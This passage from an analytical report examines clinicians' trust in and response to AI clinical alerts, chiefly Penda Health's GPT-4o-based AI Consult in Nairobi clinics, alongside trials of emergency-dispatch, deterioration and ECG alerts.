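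The logs recorded the clinic but not the clinician, so they can't show whether individual clinicians used the tool more over time or whether more clinicians started using it. If half of the clinicians used it for nearly every patient and the rest never did, the total would look about the same as if everyone used it for half their patients.

Korom and colleagues say that version 1 reached about 60% of visits, which seems to conflict with the 47%. The figures may differ because they are based on different sets of visits. Obong'o and colleagues counted all visits, about 32,000 a month, including some for dental care or laboratory tests. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* counted only clinical consultations, about 26,000 a month from July to September. At those averages, 47% of all visits equals about 58% of clinical consultations. (This is an original calculation,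 and Korom and colleagues do not say how they arrived at 60%.) Use also varied between clinics. In September it was 81% of consultations at one clinic and 41% at another.

### Who pressed the button, and when

Obong'o and colleagues also spoke to 42 staff, including 26 clinical officers, from eight of the 16 clinics. Seven said they had been afraid or sceptical at first. Some had worried the software would replace them, and others had doubted it would add anything to their own judgement. They said repeated training and support from colleagues had changed their minds. These accounts relied on memory, though, and nobody had measured their trust when the tool arrived.

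Their confidence suffered when the advice did not suit a Nairobi clinic. AI Consult sometimes suggested drugs that were unavailable in Kenya or tests that the clinic could not do. Its advice on fluids for dehydration and on diabetes drugs sometimes differed from Kenyan guidelines. Four people said it misidentified medicines, for example by mistaking Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, for an antibiotic. A clinician who prescribes Zefcolin every day will spot that mistake at once, so it could damage trust more than a more dangerous error that is harder to notice. Network failures were another common complaint.

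Many clinicians did not ask for advice about patients they felt able to manage. Six of those interviewed used the tool only for complex or unclear cases, and ten used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision. Eighteen relied on it more widely. Obong'o and colleagues conclude that developers should look for alternatives to giving advice on request, because overconfident clinicians will not ask for it even when it would help.

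This is plausible, but the interviews don't establish it. Skipping the tool for a simple cold may be a good use of time, and nobody reviewed the skipped visits to see whether the clinicians had been right. Later data suggest that clinicians also made mistakes in cases that didn't feel difficult. Independent physicians rated visits from March and April 2025 in which clinicians saw no automatic warnings. The reductions Korom and colleagues report imply that about 57% of these visits had a meaningful treatment error. It seems unlikely that clinicians had felt unsure about more than half of their patients.

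### Good advice ignored and bad advice kept

Clinicians who pressed the button wanted advice but did not necessarily act on it. They rated 31% of version 1's replies and gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of those. The safety review compared clinicians' notes from before and after they used the tool in 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. In 917 of these visits (62%), the clinician changed nothing in response to the advice.

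Clinicians were not necessarily wrong to reject 62% of the advice. The reviewers, all Kenyan physicians, found no safety concern in 63% of the original notes, so often there was no danger to correct. The visits in which the notes did contain a risk, or the advice itself was harmful, are more informative, and can be sorted roughly into the four outcomes described earlier.

| Type of advice | Acted on or present in final notes | Not acted on | Total |
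|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful advice about a risk in the notes | 118 (25%) | 362 (75%) | 480 |
| Harmful advice | 67 (58%) | 48 (42%) | 115 |

(The review itself gives 22% for helpful advice, apparently because it also counts visits in which a risk remained and the advice did not clearly address it.)

The two rows do not measure quite the same thing. Taken at face value, they show that clinicians were more than twice as likely to follow harmful advice as helpful advice, which would be worse than accepting advice at random. But when the review team re-examined the 37 replies that the reviewers had considered a major safety concern, they found that most involved an omission. In some, for example, the model had endorsed a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Such a treatment stays in the final notes if the clinician does nothing, whereas following helpful advice about a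 risk required the clinician to change a plan.

The table may therefore reflect inertia more than misplaced trust. Clinicians tended to keep what they had written whether or not the software agreed, so a clinician who kept a bad plan that the software had approved was not necessarily misled by it. Inertia is still a serious problem for a safety tool, because the tool's main purpose is to change bad plans.

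### Why Penda's own audit found no unsafe advice

Penda's quality team had examined 100 randomly chosen uses of version 1 soon after its launch. According to Korom and colleagues, the team gave 64 replies five out of five, 21 a four and 14 a neutral three, and could not judge one visit because it had too little documentation. The team found no unsafe advice, whereas the later review found harmful advice in 115 of its 1,469 visits, or 7.8%.

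Chance probably doesn't explain the difference. If 7.8% of replies were harmful, only about one in 3,000 random samples of 99 would contain none. For the 2.5% that the reviewers considered a major concern, the chance of finding none is about 8%.

The review's stricter standard probably explains more of the difference. The audit gave each reply a single mark, so a reply with four good suggestions and one bad one could still score well. In the review, reviewers judged separately whether anything in the reply was harmful. They may have been too strict at times, since many of the major concerns turned out to be matters of judgement and a single reviewer had raised 10 of the 37. Follow-up found no patient who was harmed by the advice.

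The two samples also differed. The review covered only the full consultation, which clinicians chose for a small minority of queries, often for learning or for complex cases. Neither team was fully independent of Penda. Penda's staff did the audit, and Penda recruited the physicians for the review. Three of the review's ten authors also came from Penda.

The audit showed that clinicians often ignored advice that was correct and practical. This and the limited use of the button persuaded Penda to redesign the tool. An automatic version could get the advice to more clinicians, but they would not necessarily act on it.

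### How version 2 works

Korom and colleagues describe one visit by a 17-month-old child with diarrhoea. A stool test had found no parasites, but the clinician prescribed metronidazole, a drug used against parasites and some bacteria. The clinician finished the list of medicines and moved to another part of the record, which triggered AI Consult.

The record system sent the notes written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with instructions about Kenyan guidelines and examples of good and bad care. The model returned a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. In this case the model returned red and advised stopping the metronidazole, and the clinician removed it.

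AI Consult runs such a check at five points in a visit: after the main complaint and vital signs, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment. If the clinician changes something after a warning, the software checks that part again and may return a different colour. The clinician can also acknowledge a red warning and change nothing.

The green tick partly solves the problem that a blank screen can mean either that the software found nothing or that it never ran. Penda left the tick out of an early design, and clinicians kept waiting in case a warning was coming.

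### Designs that failed

Penda first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had usually told the patient what would happen next. Changing the plan was embarrassing, even if the new advice was better. For the same reason, the doctor in the opening example might hesitate to mention a possible clot just after reassuring the woman that she has a chest infection.

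Checking each part of the notes as it was finished let the software give advice earlier, but it created a different fault. If a red warning about an earlier part of the visit appeared while a clinician was typing, the software treated the click that dismissed it as a sign that the new part was finished. It then checked the half-written text, found it incomplete and showed another red warning. Penda found this loop in testing and stopped those clicks from triggering a check.

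Penda also had to decide which problems deserved a red warning. Missing vital signs did, because a clinician can hardly choose tests or a diagnosis without them. Early versions also showed red whenever the patient's history lacked some detail. Those warnings were fairly reasonable, but addressing them all would have required a way of taking histories that didn't suit a busy clinic, so Penda relaxed the rule.

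Clinicians' complaints led to further changes. For example, AI Consult stopped flagging missing blood pressure readings in children, because Penda does not routinely take them. The model's instructions now include a note that Zefcolin is a cough syrup.

Only in real clinics, where many clinicians used the system at once, did replies arrive too late to be useful. Penda rebuilt part of the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. It had already chosen GPT-4o partly for its speed, because it thought a somewhat better answer would do less good if it came after the clinician had moved on.

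### The first month

Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who saw the warnings with 49 who did not, over nearly 40,000 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025. The software ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received.

The main measure of response was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the notes was still red. Calculating this share does not require anyone to decide whether each warning was right. It is also better than counting clicks, because a visit stays red if the clinician dismisses a warning and changes nothing.

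At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. Over the first month, clinicians who could see the warnings resolved them only slightly more often than colleagues whose software hid them. About a year with the button had evidently not prepared Penda's clinicians to act on automatic advice, even though the advice came from the same company's model and appeared in the same record.

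Lack of exposure is an unlikely explanation. Clinicians who had the warnings averaged about 144 visits each before March, and around 45% of visits triggered a red warning when the tool first checked some part of the notes, so the average clinician should have received red warnings in about 65 visits. By the earlier calculation, that would be more than enough to tell a poor tool from a good one, if the clinicians saw the warnings and learned which were right.

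Many clinicians may not have seen the red warnings. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says that clinicians often ignored red warnings because they did not know how important the warnings were, and that the software sometimes triggered inconsistently. Korom and colleagues also acknowledge that red warnings were not reliably visible early in the month. An unresolved warning could mean that the clinician considered the advice and disagreed with it, but it could also mean that the clinician did not read the warning or never received it.

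During that month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because Penda had not yet begun to record acknowledgements. In the group whose clinicians could not see the warnings, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after the software had recommended a closer examination. Penda's reviewers thought that following the advice might have prevented each death.

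### Repairs, coaching and comparison with colleagues

From March, Penda combined the repaired software with a campaign to get clinicians to use it. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained its strengths and limits and gave weekly coaching. Training sessions covered real patients whose care had improved after a red warning. Penda also told each clinician their unresolved-red rate and which tenth of clinicians that rate put them in. Many were surprised by how they compared with their colleagues.

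Some clinicians had been finishing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so warnings about the prescription came too late. As part of the coaching, Penda asked them to write notes during the visit and wait for the check before sending the patient on. After this change, a clinician could respond to more warnings without trusting them any more.

The unresolved-red rate fell to about 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at about 40% among those who didn't. Looser rules for showing red can't explain the fall, because the software kept checking both groups' notes and looser rules would have lowered the rate in both.

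Clinicians varied widely around this average. The rate for the most responsive tenth fell from 20% to zero, and most others improved considerably. Those with the highest rates improved at first, but their rates rose again towards the end of the campaign. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had lost interest. The clinicians may also have disagreed with many of the warnings or grown tired of them, and it isn't possible to distinguish between these explanations from the published figures.

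### Was it right to clear the red?

After its staff had judged the warnings to be generally good, Penda regarded an unresolved red warning as a missed opportunity. Korom and colleagues tested this by asking 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinician had seen AI Consult. The table shows how often the physicians found a meaningful error in a part of the notes, grouped by the last colour the software gave that part.

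| Last colour | Diagnosis error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours were clearly informative about diagnosis and treatment, but error rates for tests were about 30% whatever the colour. A red warning about tests therefore gave a clinician little reason to change anything.

Even for diagnosis, the physicians found no meaningful error in more than half of the visits left in red, so some clinicians who kept their diagnosis were probably right. Leaving no visits in red would not have been ideal, because it might mean that a clinician was giving in to every warning. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately about errors, which also makes the differences between the colours less clear.

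The last row is more worrying because the physicians judged that a third of the treatment plans with a green tick still contained a meaningful error. A tick is more reassuring than a blank screen, and a clinician could easily take it as approval. Korom and colleagues did not test whether clinicians checked their plans less carefully after seeing a green tick.

### Fewer warnings in the first place

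Clinicians who could see the warnings also triggered fewer red ones over time. At the start, the first check of at least one part of the notes was red in 45% of their visits. By the end the share had fallen to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% for clinicians without visible warnings. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, since the first check of a part happens before the software has given any feedback on it.

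The fall also appeared when Korom and colleagues looked only at vital signs, complaints and clinical notes, which come first in a visit. Early warnings about the history that improved diagnosis and treatment later in the same visit therefore can't fully explain it. Clinicians must also have changed how they worked, or at least how they wrote up visits.

This accounts for a good part of the improvement in the unresolved-red rate. If clinicians had kept resolving the same proportion of warnings as at the start, the fall from 45% to 35% would by itself have reduced the unresolved rate from about 38% to 30%. The actual figure was about 20%. Roughly half of the improvement thus came from avoiding warnings and half from acting on more of them. (The calculation is original and approximate, because part of a record can also turn red after a later change.)

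McDonald's physicians in the 1970s seem to have learned nothing lasting from their reminders. The clinicians in Nairobi may have learned more, since a language model gives a reason with each warning. But while McDonald's crossover trial included a period with the reminders switched off, Penda never switched its warnings off to see whether the new habits lasted.

### Errors before and after the campaign

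If clinicians came to use the advice better, they should also have made fewer errors during visits. The table shows the reduction in errors among clinicians who could see the warnings, compared with colleagues who could not, over the same period.

| Type of error | First month | March and April |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

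The first month's reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance, but those in March and April were not. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence for the value of the campaign. It is less certain that the reductions grew between the two periods. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the growth could easily be due to chance for diagnosis and possibly for treatment. The growth for history-taking was larger, and only just beyond what chance would readily produce. The reduction in errors about tests did not grow.

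UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a short commentary, warns that the reductions may be inflated because errors were unusually common to begin with and the measure of diagnostic error was nonstandard. The high starting rate matters to anyone applying the results elsewhere. With treatment errors in 57% of visits, a 13% relative reduction prevents about one error in every 14 visits. If errors occurred in 10% of visits, the same relative reduction would prevent about one in every 79.

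The extra attention also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with visible warnings and 13.0 without. The additional three minutes may be worthwhile for a sick child, but a clinic with a full waiting room has to make time for them.

OpenAI funded the study, advised on further development of the tool, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. Random assignment protects the main comparison from bias fairly well, as does the fact that the physicians did not know which clinicians had seen warnings. The interpretation is more open to bias. OpenAI writes that model performance "is no longer the limiting factor", a conclusion that suits its commercial interest in selling the model. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the green ticks the tool gave to so many treatment plans that physicians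 considered wrong.

### Did experience build trust?

Clinicians' trust in the tool may have grown gradually. They were afraid of it in early 2024, used it in about half of visits by the autumn, and were acting on many of its unrequested warnings by April 2025. At the end, 36 of the 57 clinicians who received the warnings answered an anonymous survey, and all 36 said AI Consult improved their care. But there was no similar survey at the start to compare with, and clinicians who disliked the tool may have been less likely to answer.

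The thumbs-down ratings are the closest thing to a record of clinicians' opinions over time. They fell from about 13% of rated replies in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% afterwards. Penda was correcting the model's instructions during those two weeks, so the replies themselves had probably improved. Clinicians also rated only one reply in eight.

Social pressure could explain much of the change in behaviour. Clinicians who know that managers are watching the unresolved-red rate have a reason to clear a warning whether or not it seems right. The easiest way to clear some warnings is to write more. During the study, notes by clinicians who could see the warnings grew from about 500 characters to 600, while their colleagues' notes grew from 400 to 490. The gap was already about 100 characters near the beginning, and it was widest, at 150, soon after the campaign started.

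Longer notes can make care look better to anyone who judges a visit from its record. This is a particular concern for history-taking, where the error rate fell most. Korom and colleagues also had two language models rate the visits, and both sets of ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors (19% and 22%) than the physicians' ratings did. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that language models rate more favorably.

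However, clinicians writing their notes to satisfy the software can't easily explain all of the difference. The physicians found inappropriate medicines in 52% of visits with visible warnings and 59% of those without, and a probably incorrect main diagnosis in 23% of visits with visible warnings and 27% of those without. A fuller note may sometimes justify a prescription that would otherwise look wrong, but it does not remove an antibiotic from the list of medicines, so at least some clinicians were making different decisions.

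They could have done so without much general trust in AI Consult. The clinician who removed the metronidazole only had to read the reason and see that it was correct. The campaign may have worked mainly by getting clinicians to read the warnings while they could still change the plan. If so, trust could have grown afterwards, as clinicians found that many of the warnings made sense.

Experience with the tool does not seem to have been enough on its own. In the first month, clinicians received plenty of warnings but little support, and the warnings changed very little. The least responsive clinicians also relapsed, though they had been using the tool as long as anyone. But the repairs, the coaching and the comparison with colleagues came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed. To separate their effects, Penda would have had to give some clinicians the repaired software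 without the campaign.

Later evidence suggests that clinicians did not need constant pressure to respond. Penda used version 2 without additional incentives in a randomised trial that began days after this study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that clinicians followed the advice at least partly in 77% of 1,000 red warnings that experts reviewed. Some of those clinicians may have been through the campaign a few weeks earlier, so it could still have been influencing them.

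## Randomised trials of automatic AI advice with real patients

On 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout data ended, Penda's clinics began a randomised trial of the automatic version of AI Consult. In the rollout, physicians had found fewer errors in visits where clinicians saw the warnings. The trial was mainly meant to test whether patients also did better.

Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the warnings and 51 without them. By 16 July they had enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned each patient 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group the patient's clinician was in. Six Kenyan family physicians then judged whether the treatment had failed. Treatment had failed if the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis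 or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians saw the warnings and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the warnings (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which means no difference, so the trial did not show that the warnings helped patients.

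### Why the raw and adjusted results point in different directions

The warnings look slightly harmful in the raw figures but helpful in the adjusted figure. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients in the analysis saw a clinician with warnings and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

The invented figures below show treatment failures at two clinics, one of which has more failures whatever its clinicians do.

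| | With warnings | Without warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 31 of 1,400 (2.2%) |

Patients do better with the warnings at each clinic but worse when the two clinics are combined, because most patients in the warnings group attend the clinic where failures are more common. A few clinicians with many patients and many failures could distort the raw figures in a similar way.

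The adjusted result, which was the trial's main analysis, is therefore the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model to correct for an imbalance that is large compared with the effect. The estimates favoured the warnings at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were only 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic, and the model pulls such uncertain estimates towards the overall average.

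The trial was also too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. With the same allowance for differences between clinicians, a trial would need about 40,000 patients to detect a 23% reduction reliably (original calculation). Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still, affecting 14 patients with the warnings and 17 without. The reviewers attributed none of these events to AI Consult.

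### Better records and possibly better decisions

The family physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits. With the warnings, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But notes in the warnings group were more comprehensive and, as in the rollout, fuller notes may have made the same care look better.

Some other results depend less on how clinicians write. Clinicians with the warnings treated 42% of feverish patients appropriately, compared with 46% for clinicians without them. Appropriate treatment included giving no antibiotic where none was needed. Clinicians with the warnings were also no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure. These comparisons involved few relevant patients, so they could easily have missed an improvement. Antibiotic spending was about 15 US cents per patient lower with the warnings, which suggests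 that clinicians changed some prescriptions.

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), one clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, described a case in which the AI tool changed her decision. She had taken a four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose for a cold, so she would have had no reason to ask for advice. The tool showed a yellow notice advising her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

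The trial might have missed the benefit to a child like this. If Njeri had sent him home, the defect might well have caused no trouble for 14 days, and the visit would have counted as a success. Better decisions can also make little difference to patients with common illnesses. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves.

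### What clinicians did with 1,000 red warnings

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, for a total of 91.8%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

That last figure combines under-reliance with over-reliance. The paper's flow diagram makes it possible to separate them.

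| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) | 42 |

Clinicians under-relied on the advice much more often than they over-relied on it, ignoring good advice in 206 cases and following unsafe or inappropriate advice, at least partly, in 25. Of the 716 decisions that the panel considered unjustified, 487 were to follow the advice only partly, 214 were to ignore it, and 15 were to follow it fully.

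But over-reliance was rare mainly because bad advice was rare. Clinicians followed the bad advice at least partly in 60% of cases, and they fully followed 21% of the bad advice and 20% of the good. They showed some judgement, rejecting 40% of the bad advice and 22% of the good. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 42 pieces of bad advice. Still, a clinic that switched to a less accurate model could not count on its clinicians to catch the extra mistakes.

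The 91.8% is also not the positive predictive value of a red warning, because advice can be safe and appropriate even when the clinician's plan was already acceptable. In the rollout, many of the diagnoses and treatment plans that ended in red had no meaningful error. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest were rarely wrong. This is one person's impression, but it shows how advice can be safe much more often than it is useful.

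The panel may have judged the clinicians too harshly. A red warning can contain several suggestions, and a clinician who acts on only the most important one has followed the warning only partly. The patient may have refused a test or been unable to pay for it, and the clinician may not have recorded that. The panel had also read and rated the AI's advice, which could have made its plan seem obvious. They judged 92% of full acceptances justified, but only 15% of partial acceptances and 8% of rejections.

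### Was the response better than in the rollout?

Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement, yet clinicians took at least some notice of most red warnings. Continued pressure like the rollout's campaign may therefore be unnecessary.

It is hard to say whether clinicians responded more in the trial or in the rollout, because the two studies measured response differently. The rollout's measure was the share of visits that ended with a warning still red. Among visits that triggered an early red warning, that share was roughly four in five at the start of the rollout and a little under three in five by the end of the campaign (rough calculations from the published percentages). If the colour changed only when a clinician fully followed the warning, the comparable figure from the trial is the 80% of warnings that clinicians did not fully follow, which is no better than at the start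 of the rollout. If a partial response was enough to change the colour, the comparable figure is 23%, which is much better than at the end of the campaign.

Even with identical measures, this would not be a controlled comparison. The trial used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o and excluded patients who needed emergency treatment. It also came after the campaign, at the same clinics and with a similar number of clinicians. Some clinicians in the control group may have had the warnings until a few days before the trial. If they had learned from the warnings, their patients would have benefited too, and the trial would have underestimated the effect of having warnings compared with never having had them.

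The median visit in the trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups, whereas visits with warnings had been about three minutes longer in the rollout. Clinicians may have become quicker at dealing with the warnings or given them less thought.

We also don't know how many of the partial responses the warnings caused. A clinician warned about a missing temperature may have been about to take it anyway. The review of red warnings had no comparison group, because AI Consult was switched off for the control group.

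### An alert for emergency dispatchers

A trial in Copenhagen shows that a response rate can be misleading without such a comparison. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that listens to emergency calls and estimates every second the probability that the patient's heart has stopped. The dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, can then send an ambulance and tell the caller how to give chest compressions.

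When the software suspected a cardiac arrest, the researchers showed dispatchers the alert in a random half of the calls and hid it in the rest. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1%) when they could see the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they could not. The difference could be due to chance, so the high recognition rate with the alert does not show that dispatchers followed it. Seeing the alert also did not make them recognise arrests any sooner.

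Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of arrests, while the dispatchers detected 77.5%. But only 17.8% of the software's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions.

Recognition also had little room to improve in the calls the trial compared. Without a visible alert, dispatchers missed 9.5% of the arrests that the software had flagged, so even following every alert could have raised recognition by only 9.5 percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues had sized the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The observed gain of 2.6 points would mean that the alerts prevented about a quarter of the misses, but by a calculation made for this report, the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to preventing about 70% of them.

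The accuracy of 17.8% is an average over all alerts, including those that agreed with the dispatcher. Dispatchers had sent a full cardiac arrest response in about two-thirds of the calls with false alerts, so following those alerts would have changed little. They had not sent one in the other 1,519 calls, and they had failed to recognise 54 real arrests that the software flagged. This means that only about 3% of the roughly 1,570 alerts that went against the dispatcher's decision were correct. (This original calculation combines visible and hidden alerts.) At that rate, about half of dispatchers would find none correct among their first 20 such alerts.

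Low trust in these alerts was therefore quite well calibrated, but acting on them may still have been right. Obeying every alert would have meant about 28 extra emergency responses for each additional arrest recognised, and 2.7% more ambulances sent with lights and sirens. If an unrecognised arrest is more than 28 times as harmful as an unnecessary response, dispatchers should act on alerts they believe are almost certainly false.

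Blomberg and colleagues write that they should have given the dispatchers more training, and that the software needs to produce fewer false alerts. Training that only encouraged dispatchers to trust the software would have misled them. It would have been more accurate to tell them to send help even though an alert was probably false, provided the service had enough ambulances.

### Hospital warnings followed by fewer deaths

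Two hospital trials found fewer deaths among patients whose clinicians received automatic warnings. The first tested CONCERN, a system that uses the way nurses keep records to estimate a patient's risk of deteriorating. For example, a worried nurse may measure a patient's blood pressure every two hours when the ward requires it every six. According to the supplement to Rossetti's *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, the system also uses decisions such as withholding a heart drug because a patient's pulse is unusually slow.

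CONCERN shows its result as a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. Nurses, physicians and other prescribers see the icon when they log in and don't have to respond to it. The Epic Sepsis Model's output seemed partly to reflect what doctors already suspected. CONCERN is designed to reflect suspicions too, but it shows a nurse's concern to colleagues who may not share it yet.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals to show the icon or not. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the icon (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%), and patients went home about half a day sooner. NEJM Journal Watch gives the raw death rates as 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one death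 fewer for every 250 patients.

These rates count a death only if it was the first serious event of the patient's stay. A patient who was moved unexpectedly to intensive care and later died there would count as a transfer. Such transfers were 24.9% more common with the icon. By the adjusted figures, there were about 100 more transfers and about 100 fewer deaths than expected (both original calculations). Deaths after transfer are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because nearly all the extra transferred patients would have to have died. But they could explain some of the apparent benefit, so a count of all deaths would be more convincing.

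Rossetti and colleagues report an average C-statistic of about 0.95 on past records and an accuracy above 97%, but neither figure measures how often a red icon was right. Staff did not have to accept or dismiss the icon, so the extra transfers are the best sign that they acted on it. Before launch, the hospitals had trained staff and held meetings with nurses, physicians and managers, so the trial tested the icon together with this preparation.

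The second trial, in Taiwan, tested a warning based on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 39 physicians treated 15,965 patients, and the software sent warnings about high-risk patients for one of two randomly assigned groups. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group and 4.3% in the other had died (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, found no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

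The software flagged roughly 10% of patients, and most of the benefit was among them. Their risk of death was 31% lower if their physician received the warning. If flagged patients account for the whole difference in deaths between the groups, about 23% of them died without a warning and 16% with one. They would also make up a little over half of all deaths in the control group. These are this report's own rough estimates, but they suggest that about three in four flagged patients would have survived without a warning, though a 23% risk of death can still justify closer attention.

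Flagged patients received more intensive care when their physicians saw the warning, so the physicians probably acted on at least some warnings. It is less clear how this saved so many lives. Among flagged patients, deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. That fall is remarkably large, but it is based on perhaps 20 deaths and accounts for only about a third of the estimated drop in deaths from all causes. Lin and colleagues say the precise mechanism still needs to be worked out. Several of them could profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

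Similar alerts have sometimes had different effects. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested a warning that a hospital patient's heart might be pumping weakly. It changed neither the number of heart scans nor the number of deaths. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that an alert for heart attacks did speed up treatment. Emergency patients typically waited 82 minutes to have a blocked artery opened when physicians received the alert and 96 minutes when they did not. Hospitals already know how to treat a heart attack and try to do it quickly, whereas a general warning that a patient may die leaves the physician to work out what is wrong.

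The person who receives the alert may matter as well. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a trial, published by Bailey and colleagues in 2013, in which an American hospital sent real-time warnings to the nurse manager. The warnings were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, but they did not change the rate of either. CONCERN showed its icon to the whole team, including those who could order treatment. The two systems differed in many other ways, so this is only one possible explanation.

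### Prompts to have a conversation

An alert can also remind clinicians to do something they already believe they should do. Manz and colleagues (2020) used software to identify cancer patients at high risk of dying within six months, and prompted clinicians to talk with these patients about their wishes. They sent the prompts by email and text message over 16 weeks (The ASCO Post, *Reminders Based on Machine Learning Algorithms May Improve End-of-Life Care*). According to The ASCO Post's *Behavioral Nudges Combined With Machine Learning Mortality Estimates*, the randomised study covered nearly 15,000 patients, and the prompts tripled the rate of these conversations.

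This is a strong response to unrequested advice, though the tripled rate could still be low if such conversations were rare before. The result resembles the one for McDonald's reminders more than the one for the clot warning. An oncologist who gets the prompt does not have to give up a diagnosis, and a conversation about a patient's wishes does little harm if the patient lives longer than predicted. The action threshold is therefore low, and the oncologist needs much less trust in the prediction than in a recommendation for a risky treatment.

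### How much does response explain?

The trials show no simple link between clinicians responding to alerts and patients benefiting. In Kenya, clinicians acted at least partly on most red warnings, but the effect on patients was uncertain. The two hospital trials found fewer deaths but provide only indirect evidence of what staff did after a warning.

Dispatchers' weak response to the alerts is a good explanation for the Copenhagen result. The software had flagged every arrest in the comparison, so dispatchers would have recognised all of them if they had acted on every alert. A difference that large would probably have shown up in the trial.

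The Kenyan trial might have reached the same conclusion even if clinicians had acted on more of the warnings. Suppose, as an invented example, that treatment fails for 20 of every 1,000 patients, that better care at the first visit could prevent 10 of those failures, and that the warnings identify 6 of those 10. Acting on 77% of these warnings would prevent 4.6 failures, a reduction of 23%, and acting on all of them would prevent 6, a reduction of 30%. The trial was too small to detect either reduction reliably. A larger trial, or one with sicker patients, would better show whether the advice helps.

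Differences in patients' risk of death probably explain part of the contrast with the hospital trials. About 4% of the Taiwanese patients died within 90 days, whereas the Kenyan trial recorded six deaths among more than 9,000 patients. An equally good warning could therefore prevent many more deaths in the hospital. But the recorded death rate among the CONCERN patients was below 1%, so that trial's result depended on its size as well as on the patients' risk.

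Hospitals could learn much more about how staff respond to warnings by copying the Copenhagen design. They would record what staff do, such as examining the patient, ordering a test or calling for help, in the hours after visible and hidden warnings. The difference would show how much seeing the warning changed care. Reviewers could then check whether care changed mainly when the warning was right, which a fall in deaths cannot show.

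## Which measures bring trust closer to accuracy

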